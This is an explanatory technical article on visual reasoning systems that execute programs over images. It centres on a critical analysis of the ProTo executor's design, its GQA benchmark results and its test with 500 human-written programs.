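# Steering a visual reasoning model with human-written programs

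## Visual programs and the systems that execute them

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about an image. For example, a system might receive a photograph and the question "What color is the apple on the white table?" and return "red". Many systems pass the image and question through a single neural network, which produces no intermediate results that a person could read. Others run a program, an explicit sequence or tree of instructions for getting from the image to the answer. In these systems, a program generator translates the question into a program, and an executor runs it on the image.

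A person who knows the instructions can write the program directly, without a question, and so choose the steps as well as the goal. This requires checking whether the executor follows the program and whether the program accurately records how the system produced the answer. The designs described here date from 2015 to 2021. Today's vision-language models, large models that take images and text together, can write comparable programs as ordinary code.

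### One question, written as a program

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) translates the apple question into four instructions. In a notation close to that of later papers, they are Select(table), Filter(white), Relate(on, apple) and Query(color). Select(table) returns every table in the image, and Filter(white) keeps the white ones. Relate(on, apple) takes the white table and returns the apples on it, and Query(color) returns a word for the apple's color. The program begins with the table, even though the English sentence begins with the apple, because the table picks out the right apple.

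Some programs are trees rather than chains. An example program in *ProTo* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) checks whether a bag is to the left of some wine. Select(bag) and Select(wine) run independently, and Verify_relation(left) takes both results and returns yes or no.

The fixed set of instructions and arguments from which a writer may build programs is a domain-specific language. Each instruction in the GQA language takes and returns values of particular types, which Zhao and colleagues list:

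| Instruction | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Select, Filter | objects | objects |
| Relate | objects | objects |
| Verify | objects | yes or no |
| Exist | objects | yes or no |
| Same, Different | two objects | yes or no |
| And, Or | two yes-or-no values | yes or no |
| Query | objects | an answer, such as "red" |
| Choose | objects | one of the answers offered |
| Common | two objects | what they share, such as a material |

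The types restrict which instructions can follow one another. For example, `And` takes two yes-or-no values, so it cannot use the output of `Query(color)`. The language also has no loops, conditional branches or instruction for counting.

### CLEVR and GQA

Two datasets supply most of the programs used to train and test executors. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 images of simple solids. Each image shows three to ten objects, and each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, metal or rubber, in one of eight colors. Rendering software draws each image from a scene graph, a list of the objects with their attributes and relations, so the graph matches the image exactly.

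The dataset's roughly one million questions come from the programs. The generator picks one of 90 program templates, fills in its gaps (a color, a shape, a direction), runs the program on the scene graph to get the answer, and then produces an English question from a matching text template. It discards combinations that make no sense, such as a question about "the cube" in a scene with several. The dataset is still used as a diagnostic tool, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for multimodal models, presents it as a benchmark for multi-step reasoning.

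GQA applies the same method to real photographs. Hudson and Manning started with scene graphs that people had written for an earlier dataset, Visual Genome, and cleaned them up, leaving a vocabulary of 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations. Their software used the graphs to generate 22.7 million questions about 113,018 images, with a program for each question. They then cut the set to 1.7 million questions so that a model would gain less by guessing the most common answer. People answered 89.3% of a sample of the questions correctly.

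People wrote the graphs for these photographs, so they are less reliable than CLEVR's, which come from the software that drew the images. Annotators leave things out, and Hudson and Manning had to run object detectors to confirm that an object missing from a graph was also missing from the picture. Software generated nearly all of the programs in both datasets by filling templates, so an executor's good results on them are weak evidence of how well it would run programs written by people.

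### Why a program and not a sentence

Zhao and colleagues argue that programs make better instructions than ordinary language because they are explicit, structured and compositional. Programs are explicit because each instruction has one form and one meaning, whereas GQA's English questions use synonyms and hundreds of sentence patterns for the same content. They are structured because they specify the order of the steps and which results each step uses, both of which a listener has to infer from an English sentence. They are compositional because the same few instructions can be recombined into programs nobody has written before, so an executor that has learned the individual instructions should be able to run these new programs.

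There is some evidence for the first of these. Hudson and Manning trained a network called MAC once on GQA's English questions and once on the corresponding programs. Accuracy was 53.8% with the questions and 59.7% with the programs, and the model's answers contradicted each other less often with the programs. But most of that gain doesn't require a person to write the programs. Zhao and colleagues trained a translator that turns GQA questions into programs with 98.1% accuracy, which is unsurprising because both come from the same templates. A human author mainly adds control over the steps.

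Explicitness also depends on someone having defined the words. Johnson and colleagues found everyday prepositions too ambiguous to use undefined, so they defined "behind" geometrically, so that one object is behind another if it lies farther along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground. A program that uses "behind" applies this definition whether or not its writer had it in mind.

A domain-specific language also has drawbacks. GQA's does not cover questions about why something is happening, or questions that require outside knowledge or reading text in the image. Zhao and colleagues concede that writing programs requires some understanding of programming, which may exclude people with less education.

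### Three kinds of executor

The simplest executor is fixed code. The best-known example is NS-VQA, introduced in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Neural networks first find the objects in the image, label each with its shape, size, color and material, and estimate its position. Their output is a plain list, in effect a predicted scene graph. Ordinary Python functions then run the program on this list. The function for filtering by red returns every entry labeled red, and the function for "left of" compares coordinates. None of these functions is learned, so the same program on the same list always gives the same result.

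A neural module network replaces each of these functions with a small trained network, called a module. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design. Most of the modules pass one another heatmaps of the image. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module highlights red things and another highlights circles. A third shifts the circle heatmap upward, a fourth keeps the overlap between that and the red regions, and a fifth checks whether anything is left. Training used only questions, images and correct answers, and the modules specialized because that helped them answer. Andreas and colleagues also suggested that users of an image database could write programs themselves, using queries such as IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog)) instead of English, and the trained modules would carry them out.

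Giving each instruction its own module becomes unwieldy as the language grows. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning*, count 25 functions in CLEVR and 48 in GQA, treating checks of color and checks of shape, for example, as separate functions. They instead use a single shared network that takes the instruction as an input. A short description of the instruction ("function: filter; type: color; attribute: pink") becomes a vector, which directs the network's attention first to the outputs of the earlier steps on which the instruction depends, and then to the regions of the image. Every instruction uses the same parameters, so a new instruction needs only a new description. Chen and colleagues also added step supervision, training the network on the correct result of every step as well as the final answer. They got the correct results by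 running each program in fixed code on the true scene graph. ProTo also uses a single shared network for all instructions.

### Why fixed code fails on photographs

Fixed code is close to perfect on CLEVR, where NS-VQA answers 99.8% of the questions correctly after training on 4,000 images, 270 example programs, and a larger set of questions and answers. It does much worse on GQA. Chen and colleagues rebuilt NS-VQA for photographs and got about 30%. In *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2020) trained a new scene-graph generator for it on GQA's images and got 28.8%. Methods that ignore the picture do at least as well. In Hudson and Manning's tests, always giving the most common answer for the type of question scores 28.9%, and a network that sees only the question scores 41.1%.

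The errors come from the scene graph. A CLEVR detector has to distinguish 48 combinations of shape, material and color, and spatial relations can be computed from coordinates. A GQA detector has to recognize well over a thousand kinds of object, as well as relations such as "holding" or "wearing" that coordinates can't determine. Fixed code can't recover from a detector's mistake. If the detector misses the white table or labels it gray, Filter(white) returns nothing and the later steps have no input. If each step needs one fact from the graph, and each fact independently has an 80% chance of being correct, a four-step program has all the facts it needs only 41% of the time.

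Experiments with perfect scene graphs also suggest that perception limits performance. *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning Over Scene Graphs* (Shi, 2019) reports 100% accuracy on CLEVR for module networks given perfect graphs. *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (2020) used GQA's true scene graphs to estimate how well a model could reason with perfect perception, and concluded that perception is the main factor in performance. Perception can fail even on CLEVR. Yi and colleagues trained NS-VQA on images in which cubes and cylinders came in different sets of colors, then swapped the sets. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9% because the recognition network had learned to identify shapes by color. When they gave the shape recognizer grayscale images instead, accuracy on the swapped set was 98.4%.

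Learned executors work better on photographs. Chen and colleagues report 55.7% on GQA for a neural module network and 60.8% for their shared network. One likely reason is that a learned executor can keep a probability for every possible object instead of committing to a label, so a table that looks only somewhat white remains a candidate. Another likely reason is guessing. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, many models with imperfect perception still reach the right answer through language habits and regularities of the world. Guessing this way improves accuracy, but the answers may depend little on the program.

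### Inspectable and controllable

Reasoning is inspectable if a reader can learn from the program what the system computed. It is controllable if changing the program changes the computation as intended. The word "interpretable", common in this literature, can mean either.

With fixed code, both properties hold once the list of objects exists. If a user changes red to blue, the function always returns the entries labeled blue. Yi and colleagues claim "full transparency" for their reasoning process, and the claim is fair for that part of the system, but it does not extend to the recognition networks that produce the list. When NS-VQA mistook cubes for cylinders, the code still executed the program as written, and a reader could not have detected the mistake from the program.

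A learned executor offers no such guarantee at any step. Filter(white) is another input to a network, and training alone determines how the network uses it. Information can also reach the answer by a path the program does not describe. Andreas and colleagues combined the output of their modules with the output of a second network that receives only the question, partly so that the system could answer "brown" when asked the color of a bear in a poor image. Chen and colleagues' network uses the English question when it encodes the image, before the first instruction runs.

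An executor can have one of these properties without the other. It might respond correctly when someone changes a color in the program, yet compute the whole answer at the last step and leave the earlier outputs meaningless. A person could then steer it, but the program would not be a reliable record of how it reached the answer. Another executor might produce accurate intermediate results on the kinds of program it was trained on, but make errors when someone deletes a step or combines instructions in an unfamiliar way.

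A correct answer does not show that the program controlled the system or that it faithfully records what the system did. Johnson and colleagues describe a scene with two brown cubes and a gray cylinder, and the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" A system that ignores the cylinder and reports the color of either cube will correctly answer "brown." To measure how common this is, they remove instructions from a program for as long as the answer stays the same, and call what remains the effective question. Similarly, Yi and colleagues found that an earlier system tended to generate long, incorrect programs that still produced the correct answer. A test of control therefore has to change the program, for example to ask for the cylinder's color, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Testing whether the program is a faithful record requires comparing the output of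 each step with what its instruction specifies.

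## How ProTo executes a program on an image

ProTo (Program-Guided Transformer) is the learned executor that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021. A transformer is a neural network built around attention, an operation that updates each vector in a set with information from other vectors, weighted toward those that match it best. ProTo uses attention to incorporate the program's words, pass results between instructions and find objects in the image.

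ProTo takes a program and an image but no English question, so everything the network receives about the user's request comes from the program. This makes it a cleaner test of steering than the Meta Module Network, the shared-network executor from Chen and colleagues, which also uses the question.

### The inputs

For each GQA image, a separately trained object detector first produces 50 vectors, each describing one region with 2,048 numbers. ProTo never receives a label such as "bag", so it has to learn which vectors represent bags. Using vectors also avoids the all-or-nothing labels that made fixed code fail on photographs.

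ProTo handles the words of a program separately from its structure. It turns each word of an instruction into 256 numbers and joins these end to end. Every instruction has room for eight words, with padding in the unused places, so it becomes a vector of 8 × 256 = 2,048 numbers. An object's vector has the same length, so the network can compare the two directly.

The structure records which results each instruction takes as input. Zhao and colleagues call the instructions that produce those results that instruction's parents. In the program Select(bag), Select(wine), Verify_relation(left), the two Select instructions have no parents, and both are parents of Verify_relation(left). GQA supplies this structure with its programs.

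The network also keeps a matrix of results, with one row of 2,048 numbers for each instruction. Every entry starts at zero and changes as the program runs. A person can't read these hidden results directly.

### One round of execution

In slightly simplified notation, a round consists of four operations:

```
(1)  H₁ = softmax( Z Pᵀ / √d ) P
(2)  H₂ = softmax( H₁ H₁ᵀ / √d + M ) H₁
(3)  Z  = softmax( H₂ Sᵀ / √d ) S
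(4)  o  = MLP( Zₚ )
```

Z is the matrix of results, and Zₚ is its row for the current instruction. P holds the instructions, one per row, and S holds the 50 object vectors. Each vector has length d = 2,048. The mask, M, is a grid of zeros and minus infinities that encodes the program's structure.

The first three operations follow the same pattern. In equation 1, Z Pᵀ scores how well each row of Z matches each instruction. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by P then makes each row of H₁ a weighted average of the instructions, so equation 1 is the operation that brings the program's words into the computation.

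Equation 2 applies the same pattern among the results themselves. Each row becomes a weighted average of the rows of H₁ that the mask allows, which is how an instruction gets its parents' results. Equation 3 compares each row with the 50 objects and replaces it with a weighted average of their vectors, with the most weight on the objects that fit best.

In Equation 4, a multilayer perceptron (a small, ordinary neural network) decodes the row for the current instruction into an output that a person can read. ProTo has a separate decoder for each type of output. Object outputs are probabilities over the detected objects, yes-or-no outputs are a choice between the two, and answer outputs are probabilities over all possible answers. Hudson and Manning count 1,878 possible answers in GQA.

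The equations show attention with a single set of weights, or head. The experiments used eight heads, which compute different weights in parallel.

After each round, a pointer moves to the next instruction. Each GQA instruction takes one round, and instructions that don't depend on each other's results run in the same round. The pointer also has rules for loops and branches. GQA has neither, but Zhao and colleagues needed them for a second task, a simple game modeled on Minecraft.

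### Running the bag-and-wine program

Select(bag) and Select(wine) run together in the first round. If training has worked, equation 1 fills row 1 mostly with the words of Select(bag) and row 2 mostly with those of Select(wine). Neither instruction has parents, so in equation 2 each row draws only on itself. In equation 3, row 1 matches the vectors that represent bags and becomes an average dominated by them. The decoder might then put 90% of the probability on one region of the photograph. The same happens in row 2 for the wine.

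Verify_relation(left) is the third instruction and runs next, with this mask:

| Row receiving information | From Select(bag) | From Select(wine) | From Verify_relation(left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select(bag) | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Select(wine) | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| Verify_relation(left) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 0 to a score leaves it unchanged, and adding −∞ reduces its weight to zero. (The code uses minus one billion, which has the same effect.) The third row, Verify_relation(left), can therefore draw on both Select rows and itself, while each Select row can draw only on itself. If the third row's scores are 2, 1 and 0, its weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With the same scores, the Select(bag) row would have weights of 1, 0 and 0. ProTo then compares the third row with the objects using equation 3, and the yes-or-no decoder gives the answer.

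The mask records which results an instruction uses, but not their order. If the two Select instructions are swapped, the program checks whether the wine is to the left of the bag, but the mask stays the same. The network can distinguish the two programs only by the position of each instruction. It gets this information from positional encoding, a standard transformer technique that adds numbers marking each item's place in a sequence.

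Positional encoding must also make the rows of results differ, because the four equations can't run this program as printed. Z starts at zero, so in the first round every score in equation 1 is zero, and each row of H₁ becomes the same plain average of the three instructions. Averaging these identical rows in equation 2 changes nothing, and equation 3 gives every row the same blend of objects. The rows would then stay identical in every later round, so Select(bag) and Select(wine) would return the same objects. Adding positional encoding to the rows of results would prevent this. Zhao and colleagues say they add it, but the equations don't show where.

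The equations also lose information between rounds. The output of equation 1 is an average of instructions, so only the weights of that average carry what Select(bag) found in the image. Standard transformers avoid this with residual connections, which add each layer's input back to its output. ProTo probably has them too, because without them it would be hard to pass on which of 50 objects is the bag.

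*Detection-based Intermediate Supervision for Visual Question Answering* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a later executor that has a similar mask but neither problem. The executor starts each row from the words of that row's instruction, and its equations include the residual connections.

### What the mask does not restrict

The mask applies only to equation 2. In equation 1, every row can attend to the whole program, including later instructions and those in other branches. The row for Select(bag) could use the words "wine" and "left", so in a photograph with several bags, it might pick out only the bag to the left of the wine. That would help the network reach the right answer, but Select(bag) is supposed to return all the bags. Someone reading the output also could not tell that the rest of the program had influenced it.

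In Liu and colleagues' executor, the mask blocks the only route by which a row could get another instruction's words. But their network uses the English question to encode the image, so the image features can contain the same information.

Equation 3 also lets every row attend to all 50 objects, whatever the earlier instructions selected, whereas in fixed code Filter(white) can return only objects from the list it receives. In ProTo, the row for the last instruction has access to the full program text and every object, so the network could find the bag and the wine and compare them entirely within the last round, without using the results of either Select.

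The readable outputs don't feed into later steps either; as Zhao and colleagues note, only the hidden rows do. So if the decoder for Select(bag) points to a suitcase, correcting that output would not change the answer. The hidden row may also carry information that the decoder leaves out. In their illustrations, Zhao and colleagues show only objects with a probability above 50%. If the probabilities over objects add up to 1, at most one object can pass that threshold, even when an instruction should return several.

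The equations allow these shortcuts but don't show that the trained network takes them. *ViperGPT* (2023), a later system that runs programs as ordinary Python code, gives a reason to suspect learned executors in general. Its paper argues that modules trained together end to end do not faithfully perform their intended tasks.

### Training on every step

What keeps a row close to its own instruction is mainly the training. Zhao and colleagues describe three training targets:

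- Dense supervision is step supervision, with a penalty for each output's distance from the correct result.
- Partial supervision penalizes only the distance between the final output and the correct answer.
- A reinforcement-learning target gives a reward of 1 when the program succeeds and 0 otherwise.

ProTo's training on GQA used dense supervision, with the correct results taken from the true scene graphs, as Chen and colleagues had done. If the row for Select(bag) decodes to only the bag to the left of the wine and the scene graph's result is different, training penalizes the network. This discourages the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because the penalty applies to the decoded output and not to everything in the hidden row.

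The correct results can be imprecise. Chen and colleagues based their targets on how much each detected region overlaps with the right object's box. Liu and colleagues point out that the box around a napkin also overlaps with the boxes of the nearby table, laptop and cup, so the target gives those objects some of the probability. They also show a case with several pillows where the target for Select(pillow) includes only the leftmost one. Liu and colleagues attribute overlap-based targets to ProTo as well, although Zhao and colleagues describe their loss only as the distance between two sets of outputs.

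Step supervision also restricts the training data to images with programs and scene graphs. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation because it makes large unlabeled datasets hard to use.

### Accuracy on GQA

ProTo was the most accurate model in Zhao and colleagues' 2021 comparison on GQA's test split, with 65.14% against 60.83% for the Meta Module Network. The test split has no public programs, so a machine translator generated one from each English question.

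The table compares ProTo with four earlier models. MAC and LXMERT train on questions and answers, and LXMERT is also pretrained on a large amount of images and text. The Neural State Machine reasons over a scene graph that keeps probabilities instead of fixed labels. Binary questions ask for a yes or no or a choice between two options, and all other questions are open. The last column gives the share of binary questions that would produce each model's overall score.

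| Model | Binary | Open | Overall | Implied binary share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 71.23% | 38.91% | 54.06% | 46.9% |
| LXMERT | 77.16% | 45.47% | 60.33% | 46.9% |
| Meta Module Network | 78.90% | 44.89% | 60.83% | 46.9% |
| Neural State Machine | 78.94% | 49.25% | 63.17% | 46.9% |
| ProTo | 79.12% | 51.45% | 65.14% | 49.5% |

ProTo's binary, open and overall scores are inconsistent. Every model answered the same test questions, so the share of binary questions calculated from the scores should be the same in each row. It is 46.9% for all the other models in the full comparison. With that share, ProTo's binary and open scores give an overall accuracy of 64.4%, not 65.14%. The version that Zhao and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has the same three numbers as the preprint. At least one of the numbers is probably wrong, or they come from different runs.

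The error is too small to change the ranking. If 64.4% is correct, ProTo's lead over the Meta Module Network shrinks from 4.3 points to 3.6, and its lead over the Neural State Machine from 2.0 to 1.3. Nearly all of the lead over the Meta Module Network comes from open questions, where ProTo scores 6.6 points higher. On binary questions the two differ by 0.2 points.

It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from the way ProTo handles programs, because the models differ in several ways at once and Zhao and colleagues took the other models' test scores from earlier papers and the public leaderboard. The Meta Module Network uses vectors of 512 numbers where ProTo uses 2,048, but it trained on the full set of 22 million questions before moving to the smaller balanced set. Chen and colleagues implemented the Meta Module Network by adding masks to a transformer, so its design has a lot in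 common with ProTo's. Liu and colleagues' executor, which is also similar, reached 61.31%. ProTo still led when both models had only a tenth of the training data, with 58.31% against 52.39% on the validation split.

### Removing parts of the program

Zhao and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced one part of the system and measured accuracy again. These scores are on the validation split:

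| Variant | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Nothing | 64.47% |
| No step supervision | Training uses only the final answer | 60.28% |
| Graph encoding | A graph network encodes the program in place of ProTo's masked attention | 58.58% |
| No program structure | The mask contains only zeros | 55.16% |
| No instruction meaning | The matrix of instructions contains only zeros | 33.82% |

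The published version has the same ablation scores as the preprint but differs in one comparison figure, for IPA-GNN, a network designed to execute computer code. IPA-GNN scores 29.57% in the preprint, the same as the fixed-code system NS-VQA, and 47.10% in the published version.

ProTo's accuracy depends heavily on the words of the program. Removing the meaning of the instructions lowers accuracy by almost 31 points. The network still has the image and the shape of the program, and its choice of decoder still depends on whether the last instruction should return yes or no or some other answer. With only this information, it does little better than guessing. Hudson and Manning got 31.31% on the test split by always guessing the most common answer for each narrow group of questions, such as those about the color of apples.

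Even so, the network may not use the words as the program specifies. Some words help without any reasoning about the image. For example, Query(color) after Select(banana) makes "yellow" a good guess. Hudson and Manning's question-only network could only guess in this way, yet it far outscored an image-only network, which reached 17.82%. None of ProTo's ablations removes the image, so they can't distinguish this kind of guessing from executing the program.

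Removing the structure lowers accuracy by 9.3 points. The network does worse even though it has access to more information, since an all-zero mask keeps every word and lets every row draw on every other row. The most likely reason is that the structural mask marks which results belong together, which the network otherwise has to work out from the words and their positions. The network without the structure still answers 55.16% of the questions correctly, so for many GQA questions the instructions seem to be enough, with the connections between them adding little.

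Removing step supervision causes a smaller loss, 4.2 points. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Meta Module Network. Its accuracy rose from 58.1% without step supervision to 60.4% at the best setting, then fell to 59.5% when they gave step supervision too much weight.

When ProTo is trained only on final answers, nothing trains the decoder that shows which objects an instruction selected, because no GQA program ends by returning objects. The decoder's output for Select(bag) would be arbitrary. This version still scores 60.28%, almost the same as the 60.40% that Zhao and colleagues list for the Meta Module Network with step supervision. A model can evidently do well on GQA without producing a meaningful output at each step, so a good score doesn't show that the program is a reliable record of the computation.

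These ablations compare variants of the model, and ProTo does better when it has the program's words, structure and step results. They don't show how a single trained model responds when a person edits its program, for example by changing "left" to "right".

Among the published results, GQA's consistency score comes closest to testing this. When a model answers a question correctly, the score measures how well it answers other questions about the same image whose answers follow logically from the first. For example, a model that calls an apple red should answer no when asked whether the apple is green. ProTo scores 93.45%, compared with 92.49% for the Meta Module Network and 81.59% for MAC. A network that ignored its program could not score this well, because related programs often have different answers. But a network that recognizes the red apple can answer both questions correctly without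 following either program's steps, so the score is better evidence that the program determines which question the network answers than that it determines how the network finds the answer.

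## The test with human-written programs

ProTo's scores on GQA's validation and test splits come from software-generated programs. To see whether a person could direct the model, Zhao and colleagues also had people write 500 programs, called GQA-Human-Program. With these programs, ProTo answered 70.33% of questions correctly, and the Meta Module Network answered 59.47%. This appears to be the only published experiment in which people steer a learned visual executor by writing its programs, so the details of how Zhao and colleagues ran it are important.

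### How the volunteers wrote the programs

Five paid volunteers wrote one program, along with its correct answer, for each of 500 photographs that Zhao and colleagues had picked at random from GQA's validation split. Zhao and colleagues encouraged them to make the programs long and complex. A parser confirmed that every program followed the syntax of GQA's domain-specific language, and two more people cross-checked the programs and answers.

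The parser and the human checkers catch different mistakes. The parser can reject a program that breaks the language's type rules, but a person has to look at the photograph to notice that the writer has confused left and right or answered "blue" for a green cup.

Zhao and colleagues used human-written programs partly because they were curious whether people can communicate with machines through programs, which they believed nobody had tested. They also found many of GQA's own programs awkward and full of unnecessary modifiers. In their example, a program identifies a baked good by the plate under it, and the plate by its position to the left of a tray. Finally, they wanted programs they had not used for tuning, since they had already chosen their settings on the validation split.

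The programs were new, but the photographs came from the same split that Zhao and colleagues had used to select their best model. The object detector may also have been trained on some of them. *Curriculum Learning for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) uses a different split for evaluation because the training data for GQA's object features included some validation images. ProTo's accuracy is about the same on the test split as on the validation split, so this overlap probably doesn't raise its scores much.

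The parser also limits how unusual a human-written program can be. Every program had to use GQA's own instructions, which both models had been trained on. The programs were new only in what people asked about and how they combined the instructions, so they differed fairly little from the training data. A high score is evidence that ProTo can run programs by new authors in a familiar language, but not that it could follow a looser notation.

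### The transfer gap

The transfer gap is a model's accuracy on machine-generated programs minus its accuracy on human-written ones. A large positive gap would suggest that the model has learned to run programs built from templates but struggles with the ones people write.

| Model | Machine-generated programs | Human-written programs | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProTo | 64.47% | 70.33% | −5.86 points |
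| Meta Module Network | 60.40% | 59.47% | 0.93 points |

ProTo's gap is negative, so it did better on the human-written programs. The Meta Module Network did about equally well on both.

With only 500 programs, chance has a noticeable effect on these scores. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For ProTo, this is √(0.7033 × 0.2967 / 500), or 2.0 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The Meta Module Network's margin is 4.3 points. The validation split is much larger, so its sampling error hardly matters.

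ProTo's gain of 5.9 points is therefore more than the choice of 500 programs would usually produce. The Meta Module Network's drop of 0.9 points is well within the margin of error. ProTo's lead of 10.9 points over the Meta Module Network is also too large to be luck. The margin of error for that lead is about 5.9 points if the two scores are independent, and probably less because both models ran the same programs.

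These margins are too narrow if programs by the same writer resemble one another. Five people wrote all the programs, about 100 each if they shared the work equally, and each may have favored certain objects or ways of making a program longer. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the results for programs by the same writer would widen ProTo's margin from 4.0 points to 5.6, nearly the size of its gain. The same number of programs from fifty writers, ten each, would have given a much firmer result.

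Neither score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. For example, 70.33% of 500 is 351.65. Both scores would fit an average over three training runs, with 1,055 and 892 correct answers out of 1,500. Zhao and colleagues did use three runs in another experiment, where they trained the models on a tenth of the data and found a standard deviation below 2 points. Averaging over runs reduces the variation from training, but not the variation from the choice of programs.

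### Why the human-written programs might be easier

The two sets differ in more than authorship, and several of the differences could have made the human-written set easier. A negative gap therefore doesn't mean that people write better programs than software does.

Zhao and colleagues produced the validation programs with their translator, which is 98.1% accurate, so some of the programs are wrong. Even if ProTo failed on every incorrect program and would have succeeded with the right one, correcting them all would add only 1.9 points. That leaves about 4 points of ProTo's gain, which is roughly the gain's sampling error, so translation errors and chance together could just about account for the result.

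The volunteers may also have written more programs with binary answers. An easy way to lengthen a program is to join two checks with And or Or, as in one of the validation programs that Zhao and colleagues illustrate: Select(plate), Verify(blue), Verify(round), And(). A program that ends in And or Or always returns yes or no, and ProTo is much better at binary questions than at open ones. Its test scores for the two types give an expected accuracy of 79.12b + 51.45(1 − b) on a set with a binary share b. This reaches 70.33 when b is 0.68, compared with the usual share of 0.47 in GQA.

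Another possibility is that the checkers removed faults in GQA's automatic questions. Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021) reviewed 600 GQA questions by hand in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*. The official answer was wrong in 6.7% of them, and in 4.3% the object in the question was not clearly visible. Another 5.8% referred to one object when the picture had several that fit, such as "the person in front of the cabinets" where two people stood there. If these faults don't overlap, they affect 16.8% of the questions. Removing them would explain ProTo's entire gain if it answered about 35% of the faulty questions correctly and 70% of the rest. The 600 questions came from a different split, but the same software generated both sets.

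The table shows what each of these assumptions predicts for both models.

| Assumption about the human-written set | ProTo | Meta Module Network |
|---|---|---|
| As difficult as the validation split | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| No translation errors | At most 66.4% | At most 61.6% |
| 68% binary answers | 70.3% | 68.1% |
| None of the three faults | About 70% | About 65% |
| Actual score | 70.33% | 59.47% |

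The Meta Module Network has its own translator. Chen and colleagues report that 98.8% of the translator's programs return the right result, so perfect translation would help this model slightly less. The row on faults assumes that both models answer 35% of the faulty questions correctly.

The effect of awkward programs is harder to quantify. Each extra relation adds a step that can fail, and when Chen and colleagues tested the Meta Module Network's steps one at a time, Relate was the least accurate instruction, at 44%. A person who writes Select(muffin) avoids the steps involving the plate and the tray. But the volunteers were also encouraged to write long programs, which would tend to make the set harder.

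Human-written answers could also have lowered the scores. If a volunteer wrote "sofa" and a model had learned to answer "couch", exact matching would count the model's answer as an error. GQA accepts only one answer to each question, but in 9.1% of the questions that Luo and colleagues reviewed, a synonym or broader term would have been just as good. When they accepted such alternatives, the accuracy of LXMERT, one of the models in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, rose from 60.06% to 64.55%.

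ProTo's score rose with human-written programs, but the Meta Module Network's did not. Apart from luck, anything that could have raised ProTo's score should have raised the Meta Module Network's too. Either ProTo is better at using human-written programs, or something kept the Meta Module Network's score from rising.

### Problems with the comparison

The Meta Module Network's two scores almost certainly come from different models. The network normally uses the English question as well as the program, but the volunteers wrote no questions, so Zhao and colleagues retrained it without questions. The retrained version scored 59.47%, and the 60.40% appears to be the original's score.

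It is unclear which data the 60.40% refers to. Zhao and colleagues list it as a validation score. Chen and colleagues give 60.4% in a table whose caption names test-dev, a separate split for trying out models, but their text calls the same results validation results. If Zhao and colleagues took the number from that table, the network's 0.93-point transfer gap comes from comparing two versions of a model on different splits. Calculating a meaningful gap would require the retrained version's accuracy on machine-generated validation programs, which Zhao and colleagues don't report.

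Retraining may well have made the network worse. Chen and colleagues chose its design and settings with the question included. Without the question, the image features no longer adapt to the request before the program starts. Chen and colleagues also found that skipping the network's first training stage, on GQA's full set of questions, reduced accuracy from 60.4% to 58.4%. If Zhao and colleagues retrained it on the balanced set alone, as they did with ProTo, it probably lost about 2 points from skipping that stage.

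A combination of causes could explain both scores. If 68% of the human-written programs had binary answers, the original network would have scored about 68%, and retraining would have lowered its score by almost 9 points. That would be a large loss, but the published results don't rule it out. In that case, much of the growth in ProTo's lead, from 4.1 points on the validation split to 10.9 on the human-written programs, would come from retraining having weakened the competing network.

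Someone who steers a model by writing programs has no reason to write an English question as well, so the version without questions is the relevant comparison for that use. ProTo clearly beats it, but the result can't show whether ProTo's method of executing programs is the reason.

### Missing controls

The simplest control would have been to test both models on machine-generated programs for the same 500 photographs. GQA's balanced set has about 15 questions per image, each with a program, so these programs already existed. Matching them to the human-written ones in length and in the mix of binary and open answers would have come close to isolating the effect of human authorship. Zhao and colleagues plot the lengths of GQA's programs but not of the human-written ones, and they don't give the share with binary answers.

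A second baseline, a network that receives the program but not the image, would have shown how accurately answers can be guessed from the program alone. Hudson and Manning balanced GQA's answers to limit guessing, but Zhao and colleagues don't mention doing this for the volunteers' answers. Someone looking at a photo of a red apple may find it more natural to write a program that checks for a red apple than one that checks for a green pear. If 68% of the programs ended in yes or no, and 80% of those answers were yes, a system that always returned "yes" would score 54%.

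A more direct test of control would have required the model to get both an original program and an altered version right for the same photograph. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) describes a way to alter GQA's English questions. Software uses the scene graph to replace part of a question so that the answer changes in a known way, such as from yes to no. It discards the question if it finds no replacement that suits the picture. People validated the results by answering original and altered questions without knowing which were which.

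The volunteers could have made such pairs by hand. After writing a program that checks whether the bag is to the left of the wine, a volunteer could have changed "left" to "right" and recorded the new answer. A system that always returned "yes" would get none of these pairs fully right, and random guessing would get a quarter of them. ProTo's score of 70.33% comes from single programs, so it doesn't measure how often a change to a program produces the right change in the answer.

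The experiment also did not check individual steps. The volunteers recorded the final answer to each program but not the objects that each Select or Filter should return. Chen and colleagues did check individual steps in the Meta Module Network by comparing its results with those from the true scene graphs. The network's top-ranked object matched the expected one 59% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Validation images have scene graphs too, so the same method would have worked for many of the human-written programs. But the volunteers could write about things the graphs leave out, and a person would have had to mark the right objects for those steps.

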